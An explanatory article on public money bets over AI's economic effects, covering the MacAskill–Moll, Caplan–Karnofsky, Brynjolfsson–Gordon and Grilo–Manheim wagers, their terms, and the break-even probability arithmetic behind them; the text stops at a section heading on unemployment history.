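# Bets on the large-scale effects of AI: growth, unemployment, energy use and catastrophe

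## What are people betting on, and why use money?

Some people who disagree about how artificial intelligence will affect the economy have started to bet on it. Most of their bets are about effects large enough to show in national or global statistics, such as economic growth, unemployment and energy use. A few are about whether a catastrophe happens. Usually one party expects AI to transform the economy within years, and the other expects something much closer to past experience. They agree in writing that who pays will depend on a figure published by an official agency. In August 2026, the philosopher William MacAskill and the economist Benjamin Moll took opposite sides of such a bet on US growth, as the economist Alex Tabarrok reported in Marginal Revolution's *A Big Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth*.

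### How far apart the forecasts are

*The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026), a commentary from AI Frontiers, collects nine published estimates of how much AI will add to annual growth over the next decade. They range from 0.1% to 30%, though both of those figures look different in the original sources.

The low estimate comes from Daron Acemoglu, an MIT economist and Nobel laureate. *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* combines the share of tasks that AI affects with the average cost saving on those tasks. It estimates that total factor productivity, the part of output that more labour and more capital do not explain, will rise by no more than 0.66% over ten years, or about 0.07 percentage points a year. MIT's *What do we know about the economics of AI?* gives his matching estimate for GDP as 1.1 to 1.6% over the decade, or 0.11 to 0.16 points a year, which is probably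 where the 0.1% comes from.

It is harder to find anyone who simply forecasts 30% growth. The commentary lists Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, but notes that it models world output, not US GDP. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) is a simulation in which users choose the assumptions. The economist Tom Cunningham still treats its result as a forecast in *The Curve & Economic Impacts of AI* (2025), giving it as full automation in 2034, with world output ten times larger by then. Tenfold growth over the nine years from 2025 would mean about 29% a year, so 30% fairly describes that scenario.

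In a 2021 report, Tom Davidson used the same number to define "explosive growth" as world output growing by more than 30% a year. He tentatively gave it a 30% chance this century if sufficiently advanced AI arrives. In *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), Erdil and Besiroglu put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth at about even by 2100. That is a startling claim, but it is much weaker than expecting 30% annual growth in the next ten years.

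Between the extremes, the commentary lists estimates of about half a percentage point a year from the OECD and 1.5 points of productivity growth from Goldman Sachs, along with scenarios by the economist Anton Korinek in which annual GDP growth reaches 18%. The numbers differ partly because people are answering different questions. Cunningham complains that most academic forecasts, including Acemoglu's, in effect assume that AI will get no better than it already is. Korinek and Epoch AI ask what happens if AI comes to do nearly all human work.

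The gap between forecasts for jobs is about as striking. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, said in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) that AI could wipe out half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. *How Will AI Affect the Global Workforce?* (2025), from the bank Goldman Sachs, forecast a temporary rise in unemployment of half a percentage point above trend. Amodei's figure is a level and the bank's is an increase, but measured from the US rate of 4.2% in June 2026, his range means a rise of roughly 6 to 16 points, or some twelve to thirty times what Goldman Sachs expects. Transformer's *Why no one can agree on what AI will do to jobs* points out that the US rate stayed above 10% for an extended period only in the Great Depression.

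Both figures are less certain than headlines suggest. In *How Will AI Affect the US Labor Market?* (2026), Goldman Sachs' economists raised theirs slightly, to 0.6 of a point, on the condition that adoption takes about ten years. If adoption is faster, the bank's Joseph Briggs said there, the effects are "much larger". *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why we haven't seen a white-collar bloodbath* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Amodei suggested in May 2026 that when AI takes over 90% of a job, the remaining 10% expands to fill people's time, but that a month later he was again warning of lasting job losses. Anthropic's head of economics, Peter McCrory, wrote in July that he did not expect AI to raise unemployment noticeably within a year.

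People who doubt that AI will cause an economic boom may still worry about mass unemployment. Acemoglu, who has the lowest growth forecast of all, also warned that US unemployment could triple within a decade in a worst case, as NDTV Profit's *AI Could Triple Unemployment In Next Decade, Warns Nobel Laureate Daron Acemoglu* reports. A bet on output would therefore give little evidence about who is right on jobs, so testing both views takes two bets.

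### Why bettors turn to official statistics

A bet on the technology itself, such as whether "AGI" (artificial general intelligence, loosely a system that matches people at most work) will exist by 2030, is hard to settle. Cunningham notes that the field has no standard way of defining AI capabilities and uses terms like "strong AI", "transformative AI" and "AGI" loosely. The losing side can always argue that real AGI would be more impressive than the systems that exist.

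Economists have the same difficulty with ordinary adjectives. The Kent Clark Center, which polls panels of economists, asked European economists whether AI would bring a "substantial" increase in the growth of income per person over ten years. Antonio Fatás of INSEAD replied that the word was key and he expected higher growth "by an amount which is not that large". Ricardo Reis of the London School of Economics expected productivity growth to rise by 0.6 to 1.3 percentage points and called that significant, though Fatás may well have had similar numbers in mind.

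Another reason to prefer economic statistics is that experts' long-run forecasts differ mostly because they disagree about what a given advance in AI would do to the economy, according to the best survey of the dispute. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) asked academic economists, employees of AI companies, policy researchers, forecasters with strong track records and members of the public to forecast the US economy, first with everything taken into account and then assuming slow, moderate or rapid AI progress by 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks. This design separated disagreement about AI's economic effects from disagreement about how fast it will advance, which Cunningham had argued was the main source of dispute.

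If Karger and colleagues are right, a bet on AI capabilities would often fail to settle the disagreement about AI's economic effects. The median economist in their survey, told to assume the rapid scenario, still forecast US growth of only 3.5% a year by 2050. An economist with that forecast could concede that AGI had arrived and still feel vindicated about the economy. The median respondent in each of the survey's five groups, including AI company staff, expected growth of about 2.5% a year, which suggests that AI companies are less united than their chief executives' interviews imply.

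Betting on a published figure settles in advance what the terms mean, because the agency defined the figure before the bet began and neither party can change the definition. Agencies do revise their numbers, but the bettors don't control the revisions. The bets use the indicators below.

| Indicator | What it measures | Recent level | Usual change in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real GDP per capita | A country's inflation-adjusted output divided by its population | US: about $69,000 in 2017 prices | Up about 2% |
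| Gross world product (GWP) | The total output of all countries | Somewhat over $110 trillion | Up about 3% |
| Labour productivity | Output per hour worked | US: roughly $80 in 2017 prices | Up about 2% |
| Unemployment rate | The share of the labour force that has no job and is looking for one | US: 4.2% (June 2026) | A few tenths of a point, outside recessions |
| Labour force participation rate | The share of a population group that is working or looking for work | US: 62.6% (2025) | A few tenths of a point |
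| Primary energy consumption | All energy used by an economy, counted before conversion losses and including fuel as well as electricity | World: about 600 exajoules a year | Up 1–2% |

The unemployment rate comes from Lichtenberg, the participation rate from Wladawsky-Berger (2026), and the productivity trend, an average since 1947, from MIT. In its summary of the survey, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute projects a US economy of $43.7 trillion in 2050 if growth runs at 2.5% a year, which implies about $23.6 trillion in 2025. Dividing that by some 340 million Americans gives the figure for GDP per capita, and dividing it by roughly 290 billion hours of work gives the productivity figure. The world totals are round numbers meant to show the scale.

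The last column matters most to a bettor. Real GDP per capita normally rises by 2% a year, so a 15% rise would be very unusual, while unemployment could rise by half a percentage point in an ordinary year without AI.

The unemployment rate also needs to be read together with the labour force participation rate, because it counts only jobless people who are looking for work. Someone who loses a job and gives up looking leaves the labour force and is no longer counted as unemployed. Elias Papaioannou of London Business School told the Kent Clark Center that he was unsure about unemployment but firmly expected participation to fall. If he is right about participation, a bet that AI will raise the unemployment rate could still lose.

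### How a bet works

A bet on the large-scale effects of AI needs a resolution criterion, the written condition that decides who wins. The criterion specifies an indicator, a threshold it must reach, a resolution source (usually the agency that publishes the indicator) and a final date. Each party puts up a stake, the amount it pays if it loses. The odds are the ratio of the two stakes.

The stakes fix how likely a party must think a win to be before the bet is worth taking. Call one's own stake *s*, the other side's stake *w*, and one's chance of winning *p*. With probability *p* one gains *w*, and with probability 1 − *p* one loses *s*, so the expected gain is

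*p* × *w* − (1 − *p*) × *s*.

Setting this to zero and collecting the terms in *p* gives *p* × (*s* + *w*) = *s*, and therefore

*p*\* = *s* / (*s* + *w*).

This is the break-even probability, also called the implied probability, and it equals one's own stake divided by the total amount staked. Substituting it into the first expression gives an expected gain of (*s* + *w*) × (*p* − *p*\*), which is the total amount staked times the difference between one's own probability and the break-even probability.

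Two people who disagree about a probability can both expect to gain from the same bet, although only one of them will win. In an invented example, Ruth thinks there is a 25% chance that the US unemployment rate will reach 10% in some month before the end of 2030, and Carl thinks the chance is 4%. Ruth stakes $200 that it will happen and Carl stakes $1,800 that it will not, which makes the odds 9 to 1 and Ruth's break-even probability 200/2,000, or 10%. By her own estimate, Ruth's expected gain is 0.25 × $1,800 − 0.75 × $200 = $300. Carl thinks he has a 96% chance of winning, so his expected gain is 0.96 × $200 − 0.04 × $1,800 = $120.

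If Nora, who puts the chance at 15%, took Carl's place on the same terms, she would expect to lose money: 0.85 × $200 − 0.15 × $1,800 = −$100. Her probability is well below Ruth's, but both are above the break-even probability of 10%, so both would want Ruth's side of the bet. A deal is possible only when the break-even probability falls between the two parties' own probabilities. If Ruth stakes $400 against Nora's $1,600, the break-even probability rises to 20%, and each of them expects to gain $100.

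This reasoning assumes that a dollar is worth the same whoever turns out to be right, and that the loser pays. Those assumptions are good enough for a bet about a few points of unemployment, but not for a bet about the end of the world.

### What the money adds

Tabarrok's well-known line is that "a bet is a tax on bullshit". Suppose Ruth says 25% in public because alarming numbers get attention, but privately thinks 3%. By the formula, taking Carl's bet would cost her an expected $2,000 × (0.10 − 0.03) = $140. If Carl publicly calls the event practically impossible but privately gives it 20%, his side of the bet costs him an expected $200. People who state the probabilities they believe expect to pay nothing. Tabarrok thought neither side was bluffing in the bet between MacAskill and Moll, and said he would side with Moll.

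The tax deters people more when it is large relative to their wealth. Amodei told Axios that critics accuse him of hyping his own product. If they were right, losing a few hundred dollars would hardly stop the head of a large AI company, and only a very rich opponent could match a stake big enough to bother him. The tax works better on commentators and academics, for whom a few thousand dollars is a significant sum.

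A bet also makes each party state a claim exactly enough for someone else to check, and it leaves a record of what they meant that doesn't rely on memory. Neither benefit depends much on the amount staked. When the essayist Freddie deBoer offered a bet on AI's economic effects, one of his readers defended betting for these reasons, adding that the outcome would show who had been right without anyone changing the terms afterward. The reader did not care whether any money changed hands.

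Other readers of deBoer disliked the whole idea. One called betting a social norm among traders. This reader argued that a sudden reluctance to bet is suspicious among people who bet all day, but that it is unfair to hold everyone else to that standard. Another complained that such bets end in "endless lawyering over definitions" and that the winner may never collect.

The complaint about traders is fair against anyone who treats a refusal to bet as an admission of bluffing, since people decline for many reasons unrelated to their confidence, but it is weak when two people both want to bet. The custom also isn't limited to traders. The reader who worried about collecting recalled that British gentlemen's clubs kept a betting book, where members recorded their wagers and the conditions so that everyone could see who had failed to pay.

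Haggling over terms before anyone signs is useful because it exposes ambiguities that would otherwise surface years later, with money at stake. For example, one condition in DeBoer's offer covered occupational categories so narrow that a minor one might trigger it, and a reader publicly suggested counting only those above a minimum size, such as a million jobs. The critic fears lawyering after the result is in, which careful drafting can reduce but not rule out. However, people who argue about whether AI has been "transformative" without betting on it also dispute definitions, and they have no agreed text to consult.

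## How do bets on economic growth work?

Bets on growth differ mainly in how large a change counts as a win. MacAskill needs Americans' average output to rise more than seven times as fast as usual in a single year. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, needs world output to quadruple or halve within about twenty years. The Stanford economist Erik Brynjolfsson only needs US productivity to keep growing at close to its long-run pace. All three expect AI to matter a great deal, but one of them could plausibly win while the other two lose.

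### One extraordinary year

MacAskill and Moll worked out their terms in public over two days in August 2026, and three other people joined the bet. *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) records the agreement. MacAskill staked $10,000 on fast growth, and Tom Cohen and the machine-learning researcher Samuel Albanie staked $25,000 each on the same side. Moll staked $40,000 against them and Andrew Ho staked $200,000. The totals are $60,000 for fast growth and $240,000 against, so the fast-growth side breaks even if its chance of winning is 60/300, or 20%, and Moll and Ho break even if theirs is 80%.

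This is three separate bets, and nobody is responsible for anyone else's debt. MacAskill has a bet with Moll, while Albanie and Cohen each have one with Ho, at $25,000 against $100,000. The amounts are in August 2026 dollars and will be adjusted for consumer prices, so if MacAskill wins after prices have risen by 25%, Moll will owe $50,000. He would pay it to a charity of MacAskill's choice that works on AI safety or similar risks. Nobody has set money aside for the bets.

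The fast-growth side wins if, in any quarter up to the end of 2033, US real GDP per capita is at least 15% above its previous peak, defined as the highest quarterly figure from at least a year earlier. If the economy grows steadily, that peak is the figure from exactly a year earlier, so the condition amounts to 15% growth in a year.

The peak rule matters after a recession. Suppose real GDP per capita falls from 100 to 90, then recovers to 104 a year later. Growth in that last year is 104/90 − 1, or 15.6%, which would pass a simple 15% test. But 104 is only 4% above the old peak of 100, so it does not count under the agreed rule. To win in that year, the fast-growth side would need GDP per capita to reach 115, which is 28% above its low in the recession.

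Moll proposed this rule on the second day of the negotiation. It removes the easiest way for the fast-growth side to win by accident, which is a rebound from a recession. In the third quarter of 2020, for example, the US economy grew at an annualised rate of roughly 35% as businesses reopened during the pandemic, yet output was still below its level at the end of 2019. The rule never makes the condition easier to meet, because the previous peak cannot be lower than the figure from a year earlier.

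MacAskill posted his own clause the same day, defining "per capita" as per human being. If official statistics ever counted AI systems as part of the population, measured output per head could collapse even during a boom. With 340 million people and as many AI systems, the measured figure would be half the output per human.

The fast-growth side collects as soon as the Bureau of Economic Analysis, which publishes the series, reports a qualifying quarter. Moll and Ho have to wait for the first estimate of the last quarter of 2033, which the agency should publish in early 2034. The agreement also covers close results and disputes.

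Under the bet's terms, people could become much richer without the fast-growth side winning. If GDP per capita grew by 14% a year for seven years, it would multiply by about 2.5 (1.14⁷), from about $69,000 to about $173,000 in the 2017 dollars that the agency uses. No large rich country has ever come close to such growth, but MacAskill would still owe Moll $10,000. If growth instead stayed at 2% for six years and then reached 15% in the seventh, GDP per capita would be only about $89,000, and Moll would owe MacAskill $40,000.

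So the bet depends on the peak rate of growth, which is a poor measure of how much richer people will be by 2033. A 15% year requires growth of about 3.6% a quarter for four consecutive quarters, compared with a more typical half a percent. There has been no such year in the quarterly series, which begins in 1947. The agency's annual figures show total output growing by 17 to 19% a year from 1941 to 1943, when the United States mobilised for war and put idle workers and factories to use. In China's fastest years since 1990, output grew by just over 14%. A 15% year is therefore physically possible for a large economy, but the known examples of such fast growth come from countries that had large reserves of unused labour or were catching up with richer countries. The fast-growth side is betting that AI will provide an equivalent boost.

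### The case for a boom

Human labour is the most obvious input that today's economy cannot produce more of at will. A company can buy more machines, but without more people to run them, each additional machine adds less output than the one before. If AI can do the work of people, the economy can produce more AI workers and pay for them from the output of existing ones.

A stripped-down calculation shows how strong this effect could be. Suppose an economy spends a share *i* of its output on AI workers, and each of them takes *n* years to produce as much as it cost. Ignoring wear and replacement, output then grows each year by

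*i* / *n*.

An economy that invests 20% of its output in AI workers with a payback time of four years grows by 5% a year. If the payback time falls to one year, growth is 20%. The 15% in the MacAskill–Moll bet corresponds to a payback time of one year and four months. Computers wear out or become obsolete quickly, so the payback time would have to be shorter than that to reach 15% growth.

This expansion of the AI workforce is one of three drivers of explosive growth in Erdil and Besiroglu's analysis. Another is the sudden gain in output if many tasks are automated quickly. The third is increasing returns to scale. Doubling the number of factories and workers should roughly double output. If some of the new workers are researchers, the economy also gets better designs and methods, which every factory can use at once, so output more than doubles. The size of the human population has limited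 this process for most of modern history, but an AI workforce could grow as fast as people were willing to pay for it.

AI might bring its first large benefit within the AI industry. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic plan to have their models help develop the next ones. In *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues describe how this could lead to an "intelligence explosion" in which each generation of models builds a more capable successor. If these models were then used across the economy, they could speed up research in other fields and the production of goods and services.

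MacAskill has argued for something close to this. He told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that he had changed his mind about timing and took "really quite seriously" the idea of human-level AI within three to five years. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper he wrote with Fin Moorhouse, argues that AI able to speed up research could bring a century of technological progress in a few years.

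That belief could lead someone to take the bet. At 2% a year, income rises about sevenfold in a century, and the same rise in ten years would take growth of 22% a year. But technological progress is not the same as GDP growth. A new material may exist for years before anyone builds the factories to make it, and some of the grand challenges in the paper, including new weapons of mass destruction, would not help the economy. Someone could accept everything MacAskill expects of AI research and still doubt that the results will show up in GDP by 2033.

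Epoch AI's economic simulation, GATE, gives more direct support for fast growth. *AI and explosive growth redux* reports that, with GATE's default settings, annual growth may exceed 20% once AI has automated only 30% of economically useful tasks. Reaching 30% growth takes automating some 50 to 70% of tasks. The researchers had expected automation to cause explosive growth but were surprised that so much of it came early. If the simulation is right, the fast-growth side could win well before AI can do everything a person can.

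*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) uses a later model, from Anthropic's research institute, to describe three possible paths to 2030, called modest, substantial and extreme. On the extreme path, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030 and GDP grows by 15% a year. On the modest path, AI adds less than half a percentage point to growth.

The extreme path comes remarkably close to Moll's betting threshold. If GDP grows by 15% and the population by half a percent, GDP per capita grows by 14.4%, and MacAskill loses. But Financial Express' *$44 trillion US economy by 2030?* reports that the economy on this path would double about every four and a half years. That implies growth of nearly 17%, in which case he wins. The scenario was drawn up by a company with every reason to expect a lot from AI, and even that company calls it extreme.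 The newspaper stresses that the scenario is not a prediction. It assumes that AI systems repeatedly improve themselves and that businesses adopt them very quickly.

### The case against

Moll made his economic case with Alex Imas, a professor at the University of Chicago who directs research on the economics of AGI at Google DeepMind. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, they argue that growth that fast depends on several demanding assumptions all holding at once. They also point out that sustained growth of 16.6% a year would make people ten times as rich in 15 years and a hundred times as rich in 30. Because growth would take time to speed up, later rates would have to be above 16.6% to reach the same level by the same date.

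This is a good reply to anyone who treats 15% growth as a somewhat better version of the present. It is weaker against MacAskill and Moll's actual bet, because the fast-growth side needs only one such year to win. Growth of 4%, 8% and then 16% in successive years would be enough, and would leave people about 30% richer, not a hundred times richer. Anyone who expects Moll to win needs a reason to think growth won't spike even briefly.

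Many economists think "weak links" will limit how much AI speeds up growth. Most products need many different tasks, and when some tasks become fast and cheap, the slow ones hold back total output. In Persuasion's *Luis Garicano on the Economics of Artificial Intelligence*, Garicano, of the London School of Economics, points out that however many promising cancer drugs AI invents, each still has to go through years of clinical trials and regulatory approval. He thinks AI may be as big as the Industrial Revolution and expects growth to accelerate, but not in the way that many people in Silicon Valley predict.

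The arithmetic of weak links is the same as for any project with stages. Suppose a team needs ten weeks to finish a project, and AI cuts three of those weeks to nothing. The project still takes seven weeks, so the team can complete 10/7 as many projects, or 43% more. In general, if AI makes a share *a* of the work instantaneous and the rest takes as long as before, output rises by a factor of

1 / (1 − *a*).

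Under the formula, automating half the work doubles output, and automating 90% of it raises output tenfold. Output becomes unlimited only when nothing is left for people to do. The gain would be larger in a real economy, because people can move from the tasks that AI has taken over to the ones that remain, and buyers can switch to products that need less human work.

A weak link limits how much richer AI can make people, but it does not by itself limit how quickly that happens. If the 43% gain arrives evenly over seven years, it adds about 5% a year to growth, and Moll wins comfortably. If it arrives over two years, it adds nearly 20% a year, and he loses. With ordinary growth at 2%, the fast-growth side wins if AI adds just under 13% to output within any twelve-month period. By the formula, that would require automating about 11% of all work in one year. Moll therefore needs adoption to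 be gradual as well as incomplete. Electricity is a precedent for gradual adoption, since businesses took decades to reorganise around it, but software can be distributed faster than electric motors could.

In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, the growth economists Chad Jones and Christopher Tonetti try to measure how strongly weak links have held back growth. They combine official accounts for US industries with estimates of which tasks were automated each year. They get those estimates by querying ChatGPT's Deep Research tool, which they call a "heroic measurement", and they assume that the tasks businesses automated had above-average labour costs. According to Coey's (2026) summary in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, they find that AI will raise output by 4% by 2040, which is less than a third of a percentage point a year, and that a growth explosion may not be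 detectable until after 2100.

On this account, MacAskill's bet is hopeless. But the estimate depends on measurements that the economists themselves describe as heroic, and on future automation resembling earlier waves, which always left most tasks to people. Erdil and Besiroglu's argument concerns systems that can replace human labour broadly, which would eventually remove the weak links. Coey thinks economists and AI researchers disagree largely because they differ in how seriously they take these bottlenecks. Jones also co-wrote the Anthropic paper with the 15% scenario, and so has helped to model both outcomes, under different assumptions about what AI will be able to do.

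Growth could also disappoint because of what people choose to buy. Imas expects human work to keep its value in what he calls the relational sector. In Patel, in *What remains scarce after AGI?*|

In a podcast interview with him and the economist Phil Trammell, he defines it as goods and services that are valued partly because a human being is involved, such as a live ballet. If AI makes most other things cheap, people may spend more of their income on these.

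Such a shift would slow measured growth, because the official index weights each product's growth by its share of spending. Suppose the automated part of the economy grows by 30% a year while the relational sector does not grow at all. If people spend half their money on each, total growth is 0.5 × 30% = 15%, just enough for MacAskill to win. If the relational sector takes 60% of spending, growth falls to 12% and Moll wins, even though the machines are improving as fast as before. Patel doubted in the interview that people serving other people could ever be such a big part of the economy.

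A more drastic worry is that automation leaves too few people with money to spend. In *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*, Imas discusses the writer Martin Ford's version, which is that the people who depend on wages are also the people who buy the products. The usual answer is that somebody still receives the income from automated production, and GDP includes what owners spend on themselves and on new data centres as well as what workers buy. Patel's interview also treats a collapse in demand as unlikely. I see no reason in this argument to expect zero growth. But a sudden loss of wages could cause a recession, which under the peak rule would make it harder for the fast-growth side to win.

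For the fast-growth side to win, AI must become capable enough, businesses must adopt it within a year or two, spending must shift toward the automated products, and the economy must avoid a deep recession in the meantime. If each of these had a two-thirds chance and they were independent, the chance of all four would be (2/3)⁴, or just under 20%, which is almost exactly the break-even probability. Businesses would adopt very capable AI more readily, so the conditions are not independent and the combined chance is higher. Even so, someone has to be fairly optimistic about every step to want MacAskill's side at these odds.

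### Feast or famine

Karnofsky's opponent is Bryan Caplan, an economist who makes many public bets and expects AI to take decades to have its full effect, as electricity and the internet did. Under the terms in Caplan's *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky*, Karnofsky wins $5,000 if gross world product is at least four times its 2024 level, or at most half of it, in any year through 2044. Otherwise Caplan wins $1,000. The 2024 baseline and Caplan's description of the period as the next 20 years suggest they made the bet in late 2024 or 2025.

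Karnofsky's break-even probability is 1,000/6,000, or one in six. To see what growth a quadrupling needs, call the yearly rate *g* and solve

(1 + *g*)²⁰ = 4.

To reach four times its 2024 level in 20 years, the world economy has to grow by an average of 7.2% a year (4^(1/20) − 1), or double every ten years. At its usual 3% a year, it would reach only 1.8 times its 2024 level.

The condition is much harder to meet if growth speeds up late. If growth stays at 3% until 2034, it has to average 11.5% over the following decade. If it stays at 3% until 2039, it has to average almost 21% over the remaining five years. Karnofsky can wait longer than MacAskill for AI to speed up growth, but a start just before the deadline would be too late.

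Karnofsky says he would have lost this bet in every earlier 20-year period of human history. World output grew by a factor of about 2.6 between 1950 and 1970, during the post-war boom, according to the historian Angus Maddison's estimates. Some individual countries have grown faster. China grew by more than 7.2% a year for decades, but it was borrowing technology from other countries, which the world as a whole cannot do.

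The bet also covers famine because Karnofsky expects AI to change the world dramatically but has not decided whether the change will be good or bad. If he bet only on a boom and AI caused a catastrophe, he would lose even though he had been right to expect a dramatic change. Suppose he gives a boom a 12% chance and a collapse an 8% chance. At these odds, a bet is worth taking only if the chance of winning is above one in six, so he would turn down a bet on either alone. Together they come to 20%, so the combined bet looks worth taking.

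A combined bet also has a drawback, because its result may have nothing to do with AI. The agreed wording does not mention AI as a cause, so Karnofsky would win $5,000 if a nuclear war or a pandemic halved world output.

Caplan and Karnofsky also chose to bet on what world output is "conceptually, as opposed to officially", and Caplan promises to include strange kinds of production that statisticians might miss. Karnofsky's example is a set of AI systems that build large amounts of equipment for their own purposes, without selling any of it to people. Such production would count in the MacAskill–Moll bet only if it appeared in US GDP. The broader definition requires someone to judge what was plausible, and the terms give that job to Caplan.

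The feast half depends on the level that output reaches, so it rewards steady growth in a way that MacAskill's bet does not. If both the world and the United States grew by 8% a year for twenty years, world output would rise more than fourfold and Karnofsky would win. MacAskill would have lost in 2034, because growth would not have come near 15% in any single year.

### A bet close to the trend

Brynjolfsson made a far less dramatic bet with Robert Gordon of Northwestern University, who is known for arguing that digital technology has done less for living standards than the great inventions of a century ago. They bet $400 at even odds on Long Bets, a website for public wagers whose winnings go to charity. Brynjolfsson wins if private nonfarm business productivity growth averages more than 1.8% a year from the first quarter of 2020 to the last quarter of 2029, a condition reproduced on the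 forecasting site Metaculus in *Will Private Nonfarm business productivity growth average over 1.8 percent per year*.

At even odds the break-even probability is 50%, which can be compared with the base rate from past decades. US labour productivity grew faster than 1.8% a year in the 1990s and 2000s and more slowly in the 1980s and 2010s, which suggests that the threshold the two economists picked gives each side about an even chance of winning.

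Brynjolfsson is ahead so far. By the Bureau of Labor Statistics' figures, productivity grew by roughly 2% a year from the start of 2020 to the end of 2025. An average of 1.8% over the whole period of nine and three-quarter years means a total rise of 19.0%. Growth of 2% a year over the first five and three-quarter years has already delivered 12.1%, and

1.190 / 1.121 = 1.062,

so productivity has to rise by another 6.2% over the last four years, or about 1.5% a year. The answer is sensitive to the starting figure. If the average so far were 2.2%, the rest of the decade would need only 1.2% a year, and if it were 1.8%, the rest would need 1.8%. A return to the pace of the 2010s, which was a little over 1%, would give Gordon the win. Fourteen forecasters on Metaculus put Brynjolfsson's chance at 66% in August 2026, which seems about right for a modest lead with four volatile years to go.

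Brynjolfsson attributes the lead to the delayed benefits of a new general-purpose technology. In early 2026 he argued that productivity had grown by about 2.7% in 2025, roughly twice its average over the previous decade, and that the economy was entering a "harvest phase". He thinks such a technology at first makes productivity look worse, because companies spend money and working hours on training staff and reorganising, and the statistics include the hours but miss most of the value of what the companies are building. Measured productivity rises quickly years later, when the investment starts to produce results.

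*America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that AI may yet transform the economy but that the data do not show this so far. In February 2026, the US Congressional Budget Office, which prepares the government's budget projections, adjusted its baseline for AI's effect on productivity for the first time. CSIS argues that if the gains do not arrive, policies that slow growth, such as restrictions on trade and immigration, will cost more than the projections imply.

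Productivity figures call for caution because they rise when companies cut staff without cutting production, whatever the reason. Productivity also swings from year to year, so one strong year is weak evidence of a new trend. It jumped in 2020, partly because so many of the people who lost their jobs worked in low-wage services, and it fell in 2022.

Even if AI does deserve the credit, it may belong to older machine learning rather than generative systems such as ChatGPT. Generative systems became widely available only at the end of 2022, which leaves little time for gains to appear if Brynjolfsson is right about how long companies take to adapt. Older machine learning fits his timetable better, because businesses spent much of the 2010s installing it to forecast demand, plan deliveries, detect fraud and place advertisements. On that reading, the gains from generative AI would still be ahead,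 and Brynjolfsson could win his bet even if it had contributed little. This would not affect who wins, because the terms do not require any particular cause.

### Extreme and ordinary thresholds

Caplan's *Explosive Growth Bet* describes a still more demanding bet between Matthew Barnett, who expects AI to increase world output massively, and Ted Sanders, who doubts it. Barnett wins if, in any single year before 2043, gross world product exceeds its previous yearly peak by 30% or world energy consumption rises similarly.

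| Bet | Indicator | Growth needed | Usual growth | Final date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barnett–Sanders | Gross world product | 30% in one year | About 3% | Start of 2043 |
| MacAskill–Moll | US real GDP per capita | 15% in one year | About 2% | End of 2033 |
| Caplan–Karnofsky, boom half | Gross world product | 7.2% a year for 20 years | About 3% | End of 2044 |
| Brynjolfsson–Gordon | US labour productivity | 1.8% a year for a decade | About 2% | End of 2029 |

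Small events can decide a bet whose threshold is near the trend. Average productivity growth of 1.7% and of 1.9% over Brynjolfsson and Gordon's period would lead to levels only about 2% apart by the end of 2029. A badly timed recession or a large data revision could easily make that much difference. A bet with an extreme threshold is much less vulnerable to such events. Ordinary policy changes and business cycles do not produce a year of 15% growth above an earlier peak, so apart from a war economy, it is hard to think of anything but AI that could do so by 2033.

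The drawback of an extreme threshold is that it treats a wide range of outcomes as the same. For example, economists in Karger and colleagues' survey forecast 3.5% growth if AI progresses rapidly. Marginal Revolution's *Economists on AI and economic growth and employment* (2026) reports that labour force participation falls to 55% in the same scenario. Output per hour would then grow even faster than output, because fewer people would be working. Sustained growth of 3.5% would be a historic change and Brynjolfsson would win easily, but MacAskill would lose, just as he would if AI turned out to be useless. He would also lose if growth were 5%, 8% or 12%.

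Most of the serious disagreement among economists is about growth rates in that gap. Two people who wanted to find out where in it growth will end up could make several small bets on the same series, with thresholds at, say, 4%, 7% and 15%, and separate odds for each. Moll gave 4 to 1 at 15%, and would presumably offer shorter odds at 7% and shorter still at 4%, because lower thresholds are easier to reach.

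## How do bets on unemployment and jobs work?

Bets on unemployment have a problem that bets on explosive growth mostly avoid: any recession puts people out of work. The threshold therefore has to be higher than an ordinary recession would reach, but the higher it is, the more damage AI could do to the job market without the sceptic having to pay.

### Eight percent in 2027

In May 2025, Vasco Grilo, who mostly thinks of AI as a normal technology, made a bet with David Manheim about US unemployment (Grilo 2025, *I bet superforecaster David Manheim 2 k$*). Manheim is a superforecaster, a title that the forecasting company Good Judgment gives to people with outstanding records. If the US unemployment rate averages more than 8% over 2027, Grilo will donate $2,000 to an organisation of Manheim's choice in January 2028. Otherwise, Manheim will donate $1,000 to one of Grilo's choice. They will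 settle the bet using data from FRED, a database in which the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis republishes official statistics.

Grilo breaks even if his chance of winning is 2,000/3,000, or two in three, and Manheim breaks even at one in three. When they discussed terms, Grilo's median forecast for 2027 was about 4% and Manheim's was above 6%, so even Manheim thought he would probably lose, but he took the bet because he was getting 2 to 1 odds.

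The unemployment rate was 4.0% in November 2026, its lowest since January 2025, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. loses jobs, but unemployment falls to 4%* (2026). IBTimes UK's *US Payrolls Remain Virtually Flat in November as Unemployment Holds at 4%* (2026) puts the labour force at 170.5 million people, with about 6.9 million unemployed. Eight percent of that labour force is 13.6 million, so Manheim needs another 6.7 million people to be out of work and looking for it, on average, in 2027.

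The average makes the condition much harder to meet than a single bad month would. Suppose the rate is still 4% in December 2026 and then rises by the same amount *x* every month. The average for 2027 is

4 + 6.5*x*,

which passes 8% only if *x* is more than about 0.62 percentage points. Unemployment would then reach 11.4% by December 2027. In the worst eight months of the financial crisis, from September 2008 to May 2009, the rate rose by about 0.4 points a month. If nothing happens until the end of June, the second half of the year has to average more than 12%.

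### How often unemployment gets that high

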